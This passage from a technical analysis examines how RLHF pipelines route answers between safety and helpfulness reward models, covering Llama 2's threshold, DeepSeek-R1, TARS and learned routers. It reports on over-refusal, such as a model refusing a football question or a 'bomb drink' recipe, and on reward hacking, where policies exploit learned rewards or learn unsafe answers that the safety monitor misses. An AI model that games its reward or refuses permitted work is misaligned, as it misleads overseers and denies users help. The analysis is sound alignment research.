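If a harmful prompt has no tag, the threshold can still catch an unsafe answer, although at 0.15 it caught only 55% of the unsafe answers in Meta's test set. But if a harmless prompt is tagged, nothing in the rule corrects the mistake, and the policy gets no credit from the helpfulness model on that prompt, however good its answer is.

Unnecessary tags can outnumber correct ones because most prompts are harmless. For example, if 500 of 10,000 prompts are harmful, and a tagger finds 90% of those but also tags 5% of the harmless ones, it tags 450 harmful prompts and 475 harmless ones (own example and arithmetic). More than half of the safety-scored training would then use prompts that should get an ordinary answer. Meta gives no error rate for its tags.

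The damage from unnecessary tags depends on the safety model. The harmlessness-only models that Tanwar and Atanasova trained nearly always scored a refusal above an answer. With such a model, each unnecessary tag would teach the policy to refuse. Meta's safety model was also trained on pairs in which both answers were safe, so it may have learned to score a useful answer above an empty one.

Even a perfect prompt tagger misses danger that appears only in the answer. Suppose a person with a bad back asks how much paracetamol to take, and the policy recommends a dangerous dose. Nobody would tag that prompt as an attempt to provoke harm. Under Llama 2's rule, the safety model's score is then used only if it falls below the threshold, which requires the safety model to detect that the dose is dangerous.

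### Routing by dataset

DeepSeek did not use this second check for *DeepSeek-R1*. It put each general query in either a safety dataset or a helpfulness dataset, and the dataset determined which reward model scored the answers. For math, coding and logic problems, DeepSeek used rules rather than a reward model to check the answers, for example by comparing them with a known solution or running the code. It chose rules because it had found that policies exploit learned reward models in large-scale training.

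DeepSeek trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of answers. Its earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, judged each pair four times, with the answers in random order so that position favoured neither. DeepSeek averaged the judgements and kept only the pairs whose scores differed by more than 1. It also kept the preferred and rejected answers similar in length across the dataset, because a reward model can otherwise learn to favour length.

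DeepSeek's safety model was trained on answers to 106,000 prompts, with each answer labelled safe or unsafe. These labels give it a fixed boundary between safe and unsafe answers, similar to the one the auxiliary safety loss gave Llama 2's safety model. But DeepSeek chooses the reward model before the policy starts writing an answer, so the routing doesn't depend on which side of that boundary the answer falls.

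DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before giving a final summary, and the two reward models receive different parts of this output. The helpfulness model scores only the summary, so that the scoring interferes less with how the policy reasons. The safety model scores both the reasoning and the summary, but only on safety queries. On those queries, dangerous instructions in the reasoning can therefore lower the reward even if the summary is a refusal.

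This arrangement is simpler than Llama 2's and has an advantage for group-based training. The same model scores all 16 answers to a query, so training never compares a safety score with a helpfulness score within a group. The drawback is that useful scores depend on putting the query in the right dataset. The paracetamol question would presumably be a helpfulness query, and a clear, confident answer with the wrong dose could score well.

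DeepSeek had found that longer training on the reward models could lead to reward hacking. It used general queries and preference-based rewards only in the final 400 of the 1,700 steps in the last stage of reinforcement learning, or 24% of them (own arithmetic), so the routing rule had little time to shape the policy.

### Split rewards in TARS

An academic training method called TARS routes by prompt in a similar way, and its developers compared this with using a single reward model. Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, used it to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters to reason about a request before answering. The reward is

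$$r_{\text{total}}=r_f\cdot\begin{cases}r_s & \text{for harmful prompts}\\ r_n & \text{for harmless prompts}\end{cases}\qquad r_s=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \max_i s_i<0.1\\ 1-\max_i s_i & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The scores $s_i$ come from OpenAI's Moderation API, a service that rates text from 0 to 1 for categories of harm such as hate and violence. For harmless prompts, $r_n$ comes from GRM, an open reward model trained on general preferences. The format reward $r_f$ is 1 if the policy marks off its reasoning correctly and 0 if it doesn't.

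A prompt's source determines whether it is tagged as harmful or harmless. Harmful prompts came from two public collections and from an automated search for prompts that made the model fail. Harmless ones came from UltraFeedback and OR-Bench. UltraFeedback contains ordinary instructions, while OR-Bench contains harmful prompts that language models rewrote to be harmless but still look toxic. These borderline prompts go to the preference model, so refusing them needlessly should lower the policy's reward.

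Under the 0.1 threshold, any answer that the moderation service rates as sufficiently harmless gets full marks, whereas Llama 2's 0.15 threshold determines which reward model is used. This was meant to give the policy more freedom to explore, but it also means that many bad answers get full marks. Kim and colleagues point out that a policy asked how to make a Molotov cocktail could get full marks by refusing, writing nothing, or replying that cocktails are sweet.

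An early training run by Kim and colleagues confirmed the danger. It used only harmful prompts, which is equivalent to tagging every prompt. The reward rose to 0.9993 out of 1, while the responses shrank to about 350 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The resulting model refused to explain how to shoot a goal in football, after considering in its reasoning whether the user might want to injure another player.

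Moderation scores used as a safety reward can also miss harm that depends on the prompt. Kim and colleagues computed them from the final answer, without the prompt or the reasoning. An answer such as "Yes, in that order, and keep the lid closed" looks harmless on its own but may be dangerous as a reply to a question about explosives (own example). Llama 2's safety model scores the prompt and answer together, so its score can at least reflect the question.

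In the split-reward test, Kim and colleagues examined whether harmful prompts need a separate safety reward. In one version, they used the moderation score for harmful prompts and the preference model for harmless ones, with harmful prompts making up 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the 2,000 training prompts. In another, they used the preference model for all prompts. They measured safety as the share of attacks the trained model resisted on HarmBench, a benchmark of 400 harmful behaviours, and compliance as the share of harmless XSTest prompts it answered.

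Splitting the rewards didn't clearly improve the trade-off between safety and willingness to answer. Kim and colleagues describe the results as lying on nearby curves, and using the preference model with an even mix of prompts gave an equivalent trade-off. The split version covered a wider range, so a developer who wanted more safety could get it by accepting more refusals. Kim and colleagues published this comparison only as a chart, so the size of any gap is uncertain.

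The choice of prompts had a more visible effect. Adding the borderline prompts reduced refusals without reducing safety, at least in the models trained on 50% or more harmful prompts. The improvement came from correctly labeled examples near the boundary, which a careless tagger would mislabel. The whole method also did better than much larger open models, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but those comparisons involve different starting models and training data as well as different rewards.

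### Gates and conditional reward models

A hard switch has to treat an uncertain case as certain. A gate avoids this by giving each score a weight, which can vary with the prompt:

$$R(x,y)=w(x)\,R_s(x,y)+\big(1-w(x)\big)\,R_h(x,y),\qquad 0\le w(x)\le 1$$

If $w$ is always 0 or 1, this is the same as routing by tag. If the gate sets $w$ to 0.5 for the Ponzi prompt, the explanation gets 0.60 instead of 0.21 or 0.98 (own arithmetic). ArmoRM, an open reward model from 2024, has a similar gate. A small network takes the prompt as input and sets the weights for separate scores of qualities such as helpfulness, correctness and safety.

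The drawback is that a high helpfulness score can offset a low safety score. For example, if a dangerous answer scores 0.02 for safety and 0.98 for helpfulness, and a refusal scores 0.95 and 0.20, the dangerous answer scores higher overall whenever $w$ is below about 0.46 (own arithmetic). Llama 2's rule would give the dangerous answer 0.02 with or without a tag. A gate that reads only the prompt also has the same limitation as a tag, since it sets the weights before the answer is available.

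Another option is to train one reward model and specify which standard it should apply. InternLM2, a Chinese language model from 2024, had a conditional reward model that used different system prompts (instructions placed before the conversation) for different kinds of preference. Jiang and colleagues' configurable safety model applies the same idea to safety alone.

Someone still has to make the routing decision for a conditional model by choosing the right instruction for each prompt. The model may also follow the instruction only partly, as Jiang and colleagues' model did when they deleted a rule from its policy. If a model only partly followed a "score helpfulness only" instruction, safety preferences would affect its helpfulness scores. With a separate helpfulness model, the developer at least knows which data shaped the score.

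*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a single judge and *Rufus-Air* (2026) uses a single reward model, so neither needs explicit routing between helpfulness and safety. Any routing happens inside the scoring model. This removes the tags but makes mistakes harder to find, because there is no record of which standard the model applied to an answer.

### Routers that learn during training

In all the systems described so far, someone decides in advance what each reward model or instruction is for. Some researchers instead start with a pool of general-purpose reward models and train a router to choose which one to use.

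Work on reward routing has mainly used an online form of direct preference optimization. Unlike the ordinary form, it uses a reward model, chosen by the router, to pick the better of each pair of new answers from the policy. The same model scores both answers, so only the order of the two scores matters, and different models' scores don't need to share a scale or a zero point. A weakness of this method is that one answer is always marked as better, even if both are dangerous.

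Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2024), in *LASeR*, treat the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem. The name comes from a gambler facing several slot machines ("one-armed bandits") with unknown payouts, who must divide the plays between the machine that has paid best so far and machines that need more testing. In LASER the machines are reward models. For each batch of prompts, the router picks the model $k$ with the highest value of

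$$c^\top\hat\theta_k+\alpha\sqrt{c^\top A_k^{-1}c}$$

The vector $c$ is a numerical summary of the batch, averaged over its prompts. The first term predicts how well model $k$ will do on the batch, using weights $\hat\theta_k$ learned from earlier batches. The second term is an uncertainty bonus, which is large if the router has rarely tried model $k$ on similar prompts. The matrix $A_k$ records these past trials, and the constant $\alpha$ scales the bonus.

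The chosen reward model then scores 30 answers to each prompt, and the policy trains on pairs of these answers. A low training loss means the policy learned to separate the preferred answers from the rejected ones, and the router counts this as a success for the reward model that supplied the preferences.

Nguyen and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B with a pool of four reward models. LASER averaged 76.3% on three reasoning benchmarks, compared with 74.9% for the reward model that ranked highest on a public leaderboard and 73.7% for an average of all four models' scores. Averaging also took twice as long, because all four models had to score every answer. Choosing a model at random for each batch gave 74.7%, almost as good as using the top-ranked model. A classifier trained to pick a model from the prompt, the nearest equivalent to a tagger, did no better than random choice, at 74.6%.

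LASER's measure of success is a weakness for safety, because a low loss shows that the policy could easily learn a preference, but the preference may still be wrong. Suppose one reward model correctly scores a careful answer higher than a dangerous one, but the distinction is subtle, so the policy's loss is 0.47. Another model always scores the more compliant answer higher, which is easier to learn, so the loss is 0.13 (own example). LASER would treat the second model as the more successful choice. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their router doesn't consider trade-offs between safety and usefulness. They suggest adding a harmful-content classifier to the pool, but the router would still use it only when its preferences were likely to give a lower loss.

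BayesianRouter chooses a reward model separately for each pair of answers. Wu and Lu (2025) argue in *Reward Model Routing in Alignment* that prompts in the same batch may need different reward models. They also found that LASER's bandit algorithm often settled on a single model after a few batches. BayesianRouter reads both answers as well as the prompt, so in principle it can respond to a risk that appears only in an answer.

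The router first learns from 50,402 pairs that people have judged. Wu and Lu run every reward model in the pool on each pair and record whether it picks the right answer. One part of the router uses a ranking loss over the reward models to learn from pairs that some models got right and others got wrong. A second part predicts separately whether each model will be right, so the router can also learn from the remaining pairs. This adds a classification term to a ranking loss, as the auxiliary loss does in a safety model, but the term classifies the reward models' judgements rather than the safety of answers.

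During the policy's training, the router keeps a belief about each reward model $n$ in the form of a normal distribution over its weights, with mean $\mu_n$ and covariance $\Sigma_n$. It uses Thompson sampling: for each pair, it draws one random set of weights per model and picks the model that looks best under that draw,

$$n^*=\arg\max_n\; h^\top w_n,\qquad w_n\sim\mathcal N(\mu_n,\Sigma_n)$$

where $h$ is a numerical summary of the prompt and both answers. A model about which the router is uncertain gets widely varying draws, so it sometimes wins and gets another trial. The first stage supplies the starting means. After each choice the router updates its belief about the model it used, again treating a low training loss as success.

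The results below are from Wu and Lu. The first three rows are win rates against the starting policy, judged by GPT-4 on AlpacaEval-2, and the last two are accuracies.

| Benchmark | BayesianRouter | Best single reward model | LASER | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval-2 | 63.2% | 61.9% | 60.5% | 58.4% |
| MT-Bench | 58.8% | 56.3% | 51.3% | 52.5% |
| Chat-Arena-Hard | 66.2% | 64.8% | 62.4% | 61.2% |
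| GSM8K | 75.7% | 74.5% | 74.0% | 73.5% |
| MMLU | 57.4% | 57.0% | 56.4% | 56.1% |

BayesianRouter came first on all five benchmarks, but beat the best single reward model by at most 2.5 points. LASER did worse than the best single model on all five. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the routers, because a developer wouldn't know beforehand which single model would be best. All five benchmarks test instruction following or reasoning, so they don't measure whether routing made the chatbot less harmful.

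Before any chatbot training, Wu and Lu tested the router on 2,939 pairs from RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. Over all subjects, the reward models it chose picked the right answer 87.9% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the best single model. On safety pairs, they were right 96.2% of the time, compared with 97.6% for the best single model. The router therefore made over 50% more errors on safety pairs than always using that best single model would have (own arithmetic).

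Nothing in the router's training discourages this, because a wrong choice between two bomb-making answers counts the same as a wrong choice between two summaries. Training can therefore produce a router that makes a few more safety errors but gets better results elsewhere. A developer could give safety pairs more weight or always send them to one model, but Wu and Lu test neither.

Replaying the same pairs gives a rough measure of how well the training loss identifies correct judgements. A router that learned only from the loss picked a model with the right answer 85.7% of the time, slightly more often than random selection (84.5%). A router that learned only from the human-judged pairs reached 87.9%, and adding the loss raised this to 88.2%, so most of the router's skill evidently came from labelled data. A router meant to protect safety would probably need safety labels too, enough to cover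 the cases where its reward models disagree.

### Risk that appears late in a conversation

The tagger has to process the whole conversation and assign a new tag at every turn, because a conversation can become dangerous gradually. For example, a user might ask how to store cleaning products, then which ones react with each other, and finally which reaction would fill a closed room with gas most quickly. A tag based on only the first message would miss the danger, and one based on only the latest message might miss it too if the user worded the last question as "and the quickest?"

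Llama 2's reward models take earlier turns as part of the prompt, and Meta's comparisons averaged 3.9 turns per dialogue. The safety model can therefore score the last answer in context, and its score is used whenever it falls below the 0.15 threshold, even if the conversation has no tag. But it scores one answer at a time, so if a user spreads a dangerous procedure over ten harmless-looking answers, each may score above 0.15 unless the safety model has learned to recognise the procedure across them.

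Neither DeepSeek-R1's routing nor TARS's has such a second chance. Kim and colleagues mention Crescendo, an attack that escalates over several turns, as a known threat to chatbots, but all their evaluations use a single turn. LASER has a further problem because it averages the prompts in a batch before choosing a reward model. In a batch of 32, one conversation that has turned dangerous contributes only about 3% of the average (own example and arithmetic), so it would rarely change which model LASER chooses.

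## Why the routing rule depends on the auxiliary loss

Llama 2's routing rule depends on the answer only when the prompt is untagged. In that case, an answer with a safety score below 0.15 gets that score as its reward, and any other answer gets its helpfulness score. The same threshold applies to recipes, medical questions and requests for jokes, so the rule works well only if a safety score means the same thing for all of them. The auxiliary safety loss encourages this consistency, which the ranking loss doesn't guarantee.

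### One threshold for every prompt

A safety score is calibrated if it works as a probability. In the definition that Jiang and colleagues use, adapted here to safety,

$$\Pr\big(\text{the answer is safe}\mid R_s=s\big)=s$$

so 15% of the answers that score 0.15 should be safe.

For the routing threshold to be fair, the scores have to be calibrated within each kind of prompt, not just on average. Suppose half of the answers that score 0.15 are about cooking and half are about chemistry, and that 28% of the cooking answers and 2% of the chemistry answers are safe (own example). Overall, 15% are safe, so the model is perfectly calibrated at that score. But a threshold there is much harsher on cooking, because far more of the cooking answers around it are safe.

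The ranking loss doesn't change if scores shift by an amount that depends only on the prompt, because that amount cancels out. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning, warns against treating a raw score as an absolute measure of quality.

Ranking-trained models can still be well calibrated on the gap between two answers' scores. Bai and colleagues sorted pairs of answers by this gap and found that how often people preferred the higher-scoring answer matched the model's predictions well. A gap of 1.5, which predicts that 82% of people will prefer the higher-scoring answer, can therefore be trustworthy even when neither score indicates whether the answer is safe. Accurate gaps don't help the threshold, because it applies to one answer at a time.

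One remedy is to convert the scores after training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a guide to fast decision models, says that routing and safety gating need an extra calibration layer on top of a Bradley-Terry reward model. Such a layer can correct scores that are too extreme or too high overall, but if its only input is the score, it can't correct an error that varies with the prompt. If an unsafe chemistry answer has a raw score of 2 and a safe cooking answer has −2, any layer that preserves the order of scores would rate the chemistry answer as safer (own derivation). The correction also has to use the prompt, which the auxiliary loss does by training the whole network on both prompt and answer.

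Comparisons between answers to different prompts would also help. If annotators judged whether a chemistry answer was safer than a cooking answer, the two prompt-dependent amounts would no longer cancel, and training would move the scores onto a common scale. The developer would still need some labelled answers to set the threshold on that scale (own derivation).

Training a classifier on safety labels doesn't guarantee that it is calibrated, meaning that its predicted probabilities match actual frequencies. Jiang and colleagues measured the gap between the two for several models, including Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, which are trained on safety labels.

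| Calibration error | BeaverTails | WildGuardMix | CoSApien |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.119 | 0.051 | 0.169 |
| ShieldGemma | 0.092 | 0.042 | 0.156 |
| Jiang and colleagues' model | 0.017 | 0.047 | 0.076 |

Across these collections, each model's largest error is at least three times its smallest (own calculation). Part of the difference comes from CoSApien's unusual policies, which the models had not seen in training. Even so, a threshold chosen on one collection would mean something different on another.

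In practice, a safety model trained only on rankings works better with a fixed threshold than the mathematics alone would suggest. Meta's ranking-only model scored 73.0% of unsafe answers below 0.5, and adding the auxiliary loss raised this to 90.4%. If scores had drifted freely from prompt to prompt, a fixed threshold of 0.5 would hardly have worked. So the routing rule depends only partly on the auxiliary loss. How much it depends on the loss at the 0.15 threshold is unknown, because Touvron and colleagues compared the two models only at 0.5.

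### Where ranking is enough

Meta also used the safety model for a task that needs no calibration. In context distillation, Meta put a safety instruction such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" before an adversarial prompt and had the chatbot answer, then fine-tuned the chatbot on that answer without the instruction, so that it would learn to answer as if the instruction were always there.

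The safety instruction sometimes made answers worse. When a user asked whether the Republican Party's symbol is an elephant because its members are "fat and lazy", the ordinary answer explained that the symbol came from a cartoon by Thomas Nast. The answer written under the safety instruction was a lecture about stereotypes that never mentioned the cartoon. Touvron and colleagues found that the technique improved answers that initially had low safety scores but could worsen those that had high ones.

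Meta therefore kept the new answer $g'$ only if the safety model scored it above the original answer $g$:

$$R_s(g'\mid p)>R_s(g\mid p)$$

Both answers belong to the same prompt, so adding the same amount to both raw scores doesn't change the result. A model trained only on rankings could make this comparison. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues generally that a reward model used to rank outputs needs to order them correctly, and that predicting accurate probabilities is a separate and potentially harder goal.

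Even a well-calibrated safety model will let needless refusals into the fine-tuning data if it consistently scores refusals above good answers. Meta limited this problem by using context distillation only on adversarial prompts.

### A comedy roast scored both ways

One of Meta's published examples shows how much can depend on a small shift in the safety score. A user about to take part in a comedy roast asks for "hilariously spicy" jokes. Meta collected answers from chatbots trained with increasing amounts of safety data and published both scores for five of them. The last two columns below show the result of applying the routing rule to those scores (own calculation).

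| Answer | Safety | Helpfulness | Reward with a tag | Reward without a tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh roast | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Milder roast | 0.18 | 0.66 | 0.18 | 0.66 |
| Refusal followed by gentle jokes | 0.91 | 0.48 | 0.91 | 0.48 |
| Refusal with general advice | 0.94 | 0.41 | 0.94 | 0.41 |
| Similar refusal, more safety data | 0.93 | 0.38 | 0.93 | 0.38 |

When the prompt has a safety tag, a refusal scores highest, at 0.94. On an untagged prompt, the milder roast scores highest, at 0.66, while the other roast gets 0.05, even though the two are almost equally helpful and both end with a reminder not to hurt anyone.

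The milder roast narrowly passes the threshold. Its safety score of 0.18 corresponds to a raw score of −1.52, and the threshold of 0.15 corresponds to −1.73. Subtracting 0.22 from the raw safety score of every answer to this prompt would put the roast below the threshold, and the refusal with gentle jokes would rank first instead. For comparison, the raw scores of the five answers span 5.7. Adding 1.21 to every raw score would put the harsh roast above the threshold, with a reward of 0.65 (own arithmetic).

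Neither shift would change the ranking loss, so comparisons between answers to this prompt can't determine which answer should win, but a safety label on the milder roast could. The classification term pushes that roast's score up, away from the threshold, if annotators label it safe, and down, probably below 0.15, if they label it unsafe.

Meta's explanation of how Ponzi schemes work has a safety score of 0.21, so it also gets through on an untagged prompt, where it receives 0.98 for helpfulness. Lowering its raw safety score by just over 0.41 would stop it (own arithmetic). Touvron and colleagues present the explanation as an example of the unsafe answers they train their chatbots not to give. If they are right, it is an unsafe answer that only a tag could have stopped at a score of 0.21. Meta may well have tagged this prompt, which also asks how the "masterminds" set up the scheme.

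Both cases show that the threshold is lenient. If the safety scores are calibrated, an answer that scores 0.18 has an 82% chance of being unsafe, but the routing rule still rewards it for helpfulness.

### How many unsafe answers the threshold catches

Touvron and colleagues report that, on Meta's safety test set, 89% of the answers flagged at the 0.15 threshold are unsafe (precision), and the threshold catches 55% of all unsafe answers (recall).

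Converting these rates into counts requires the share of answers that are unsafe. Meta's labels imply that this share is 44% in its safety data, and the first column below assumes the same for the test set. The second column assumes that only 1% of answers are unsafe, which may be closer to ordinary use, and that the threshold's error rates stay the same. Both columns are for 1,000 answers (own arithmetic).

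| | 44% unsafe | 1% unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers | 440 | 10 |
| Unsafe answers flagged | 242 | 5.5 |
| Unsafe answers missed | 198 | 4.5 |
| Safe answers flagged | 30 | 53 |
| Precision | 89% | 9% |

The threshold flags about 5.3% of safe answers in both cases. These false alarms hardly matter when unsafe answers are common, but they outnumber correct flags by almost ten to one when unsafe answers are rare.

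The second assumption is probably too pessimistic. Safe answers in Meta's test set reply to prompts that annotators wrote to provoke bad behaviour, so many of them must discuss dangerous subjects. Most answers to ordinary prompts don't, so the safety model should flag fewer of them. But if only 1% of answers are unsafe, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5.3% to about 0.56% for half of the flagged answers to be unsafe (own arithmetic).

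The mismatch between how the threshold was tested and how it is used matters more than the exact precision and recall. Meta measured both on adversarial prompts, many of which would presumably carry a safety tag in training. The threshold matters only on untagged prompts, for which Touvron and colleagues report neither measure.

The auxiliary loss has the same limitation if Meta's helpfulness comparisons had no safety labels, which is probably the case. The model would then learn the boundary between safe and unsafe responses from adversarial prompts, although the threshold matters mainly for ordinary ones. What it learns may carry over to ordinary prompts, since the same network scores both, but the published results don't confirm this.

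Bayes' rule shows how much the meaning of a score could change with the share of unsafe answers. Suppose the model is perfectly calibrated when 44% of answers are unsafe, so an answer scoring 0.15 has a 15% chance of being safe. If only 1% of answers are unsafe, and safe and unsafe answers each keep the same spread of scores, that chance rises to 93%. To flag answers with the same certainty as before, Meta would need a threshold of about 0.002 on ordinary prompts (own derivation). The model could learn to adjust its scores for ordinary prompts, but it would need labelled examples of them.

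The 0.15 threshold also misses many unsafe answers. With the auxiliary loss, 90.4% of unsafe answers score below 0.5, but only 55% score below 0.15. If both figures describe the same model on the same test set, about 156 of the 440 unsafe answers score between 0.15 and 0.5 (own arithmetic). The safety model rates each of these as more likely unsafe than safe, but on an untagged prompt the reward would not use its score. Raising the threshold to 0.5 would catch them but also cause more false alarms. How many more depends on the precision at 0.5, which Touvron and colleagues don't report.

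### Answers close to the threshold

At the threshold, the reward of an untagged answer switches from its safety score to its helpfulness score. If the helpfulness score is 0.98, raising the safety score from 0.14 to 0.16 raises the raw safety score by 0.16 and the raw reward by 5.7, about 36 times as much (own arithmetic). A small error in the safety score can therefore cause a large error in the reward.

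The size of such errors in Llama 2's safety model is unknown, but they can be considerable in cruder systems. Weng and Li (2026), in *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, asked seven models that read images and text whether an input was unsafe, using 15 equivalent wordings of the instruction. Across these wordings, the probability of "unsafe" for the same input had an average standard deviation of 0.16 to 0.30. A trained reward model takes no such instruction, so its scores should be steadier, but any variation in them matters most for answers close to a hard threshold.

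The auxiliary loss can help by moving answers' scores away from the threshold. Suppose the raw scores of unsafe answers have a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 1. About 77% of them would pass the threshold, and 13% would lie within 0.22 of it, the gap that decided the outcome in the roast example. If the classification term moved the mean to −3, only 10% would pass and 8% would lie within 0.22 of the threshold (own example and arithmetic, assuming a normal distribution).

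Touvron and colleagues saw a related effect in Meta's helpfulness model. Adding a margin to the ranking loss pushed scores towards the two extremes, especially when the margin was large. They took this as a reason to work on calibration in future, since algorithms such as PPO can be sensitive to changes in the distribution of rewards. They published no chart showing how the auxiliary safety loss changes the distribution of scores.

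Scores can also become too extreme. Jiang and colleagues argue that safety classifiers produce sharply peaked probabilities, which give a policy little signal about whether its answers are improving, and that chatbots trained on them tend to refuse harmless requests. The routing threshold works best when few answers score near it, but the policy learns most when scores still distinguish bad answers from terrible ones. Keeping the ranking loss alongside the classification term helps preserve that distinction.

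The auxiliary loss does harm if it pushes harmless answers on sensitive subjects below the threshold. Touvron and colleagues note that Llama 2-Chat had trouble with prompts containing words common in unsafe answers, such as "bomb". One user asked how to make "a bomb drink" for a party and got a refusal that called the drink illegal and dangerous. If annotators mostly saw the word in requests for explosives, the safety model would learn from their labels to give lower safety scores when the word appears.

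Suppose, as an invented example, that a good cocktail recipe gets a safety score of 0.12 for this reason. On an untagged prompt, its reward might fall from 0.90 to 0.12. A refusal passes the safety threshold, so its reward is its helpfulness score, which is usually low. Among the refusals Meta published, the one to the dishonest car dealer scored 0.20 for helpfulness, which is higher than the recipe's reward, and one to a question about a dessert scored 0.07, which is lower. A false alarm on an untagged prompt therefore removes most of the reward for a good answer, but it doesn't always train the policy to refuse.

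The dessert refusal's real score also shows that an unsafe answer could outrank a safe but useless one. On an untagged prompt, the refusal's helpfulness score of 0.07 would rank it below a hypothetical unsafe answer with a safety score of 0.14. This defect affects only safe answers with helpfulness scores below 0.15, but Meta's examples include several, such as a refusal to discuss going out for pizza that scored 0.04.

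Some newer rules avoid both problems. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a method that still routes by prompt type and prioritizes safety on harmful prompts. On harmless prompts, it takes the minimum of the safety, usefulness and honesty scores, so safety alone can't earn a high reward. A minimum changes gradually as the scores change, without a jump, and an answer can't gain from being unsafe.

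If the reward were the lower of each answer's two scores, the refusal with gentle jokes would win on the roast prompt with 0.48, and the milder roast would get only 0.18 (own calculation). Using the minimum removes the jump but makes calibration more important, because it compares a safety score directly with a helpfulness score for every answer, so both models' scores have to be on the same scale.

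### Why safety tags reward caution

On tagged prompts, Llama 2's rule bases the reward only on the safety score, not on helpfulness. In the roast example, this favours refusing. The refusal with gentle jokes scores higher on helpfulness than the plain refusal, at 0.48 against 0.41, but its safety score is 0.03 lower, so it receives a lower reward.

A question about a dessert called "sex in a pan" is an even clearer case. Meta published answers from six chatbots trained with different amounts of safety data, from none to all of it. The safety score rose at every step from 0.47 with 1% of the data to 0.92 with all of it, while the helpfulness score fell from 0.18 to 0.07. The answer with the highest safety score warned the user against sexual activity with inanimate objects, and it would earn the highest reward if the prompt had a safety tag. None of the six chatbots described the dessert correctly,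 so routing couldn't have selected a good answer with or without the tag.

The safety model doesn't always prefer the most cautious answer. For a role-play prompt about a pizza lover who calls pineapple on pizza "an abomination", Meta's safety model gave its highest score, 0.74, to an enthusiastic answer with a helpfulness score of 0.91. If the prompt were tagged, that answer would get the highest reward. But a refusal to discuss pizza came second with 0.70, ahead of four friendly and harmless answers. A safety model that scores answers this way will reward some needless refusals, and on a tagged prompt no other model's score can offset this.

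Better calibration helps only partly here. If annotators label both a refusal and a good harmless answer as safe, the classification term pushes both scores towards 1, narrowing the gap between them, but the ranking loss still determines which scores higher. If annotators choose the more cautious answer when comparing for safety, the policy learns caution, however well the labels calibrate the threshold.

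OpenAI's more recent approach keeps helpfulness in the reward on safety-related prompts. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), a clearly unsafe answer gets no reward, but a safe answer also scores poorly if it is unhelpful. Helpfulness includes doing what the user asked and offering safe alternatives. A refusal followed by gentle jokes would presumably get credit for the jokes, whereas Llama 2's rule gives it none.

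Removing helpfulness from the reward can lead a model to refuse too often. *Don't Walk the Line* (2025), a study of training chatbots that work behind a safety filter, reports that a small model trained with a safety classifier's feedback drifted towards refusing almost everything. Larger models in the study didn't, so the risk may depend on whether a model is capable enough to find answers that are both safe and useful.

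### Calibration drift

A threshold that works at the start of training may stop working as the policy changes. The simplest cause is that the policy becomes safer. Suppose training reduces unsafe answers from 44% to 10% and the safety model's error rates stay the same. Of 1,000 answers, the threshold would then flag 55 unsafe ones and 48 safe ones, so precision, the share of flagged answers that are actually unsafe, would fall from 89% to 53% (own arithmetic).

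Training also favors unsafe answers that the safety model misses. The 242 unsafe answers that the threshold catches in the first case get low rewards, so the policy learns to avoid them. The 198 that it misses get their helpfulness scores as rewards, and these may be high. In the extreme case where training removes all of the first group and none of the second, the threshold misses every remaining unsafe answer. Its recall on the new policy is then zero, even though neither the safety model nor the threshold has changed (own example).

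Reward models also become less accurate on answers unlike their training data. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains this formally. Training finds the reward model that best fits human judgement on the training answers. If no available model can represent that judgement perfectly, a different one will best fit a later policy's answers. RLHF with a fixed reward model may therefore miss the best policy even with unlimited data.

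*A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (2023) tested reward models on unfamiliar text. Their accuracy fell, more for unfamiliar answers than for unfamiliar prompts. They stayed well calibrated on unfamiliar prompts and, surprisingly, on answers very different from the training data, but they were overconfident on answers that were only slightly different. A policy under training mostly produces these slightly different answers, because the penalty for drifting keeps it fairly close to where it started.

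Safety classifiers have a similar weakness. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) found them overconfident, badly calibrated under attack and unreliable on answers from different language models. Temperature scaling, which divides every logit by the same number before converting it to a probability, was the best correction it tested for classifying answers. Dividing by 2, for example, would change a probability of 0.15 to 0.30 (own arithmetic). This would reduce overconfidence but also move answers across a fixed threshold, so the developer would have to choose the threshold again. It wouldn't correct errors that differ between prompts.

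A correction fitted to old data may also fail on new data, even if it fit the old data better than the alternatives. In Weng and Li's tests on the benchmark used for fitting, calibrating the best single wording of the instruction beat calibrating an average over 15 wordings for all seven models. On another benchmark, without refitting, the average did better for six of the seven.

Drift isn't inevitable over a short run. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) tracked a reward that estimated the probability that an answer was correct, over 100 training steps and 25,600 answers from a small policy, Qwen3-1.7B. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy, measured with an answer key, throughout the run, so the policy didn't learn to inflate its reward. This is good evidence that a calibrated reward can stay reliable during training. But correctness with an answer key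 is a much clearer standard than safety, and Meta trained its models for 200 to 400 PPO iterations after several earlier rounds.

The usual defence is to keep collecting data from the current policy. Bai and colleagues trusted their reward models' calibration only on answers like those in the training set, and gave this as a reason to update the models as policies improve. Touvron and colleagues at Meta collected comparisons weekly, using answers from their latest chatbots. They also compared their reward models with a more general one trained on open data and found no sign of the models diverging from it. They suggest that the regular updates may have prevented this.

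New comparisons keep the ranking current, but the threshold needs new safety labels too. Meta's annotators supplied both during safety annotation, so the auxiliary loss could move the boundary with each batch. But Touvron and colleagues report only one precision and one recall for the 0.15 threshold, and don't say whether Meta rechecked it between rounds. Rechecking would take fairly little work, since it needs labels on a sample of the policy's latest answers and no new training.

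### Testing the two parts together

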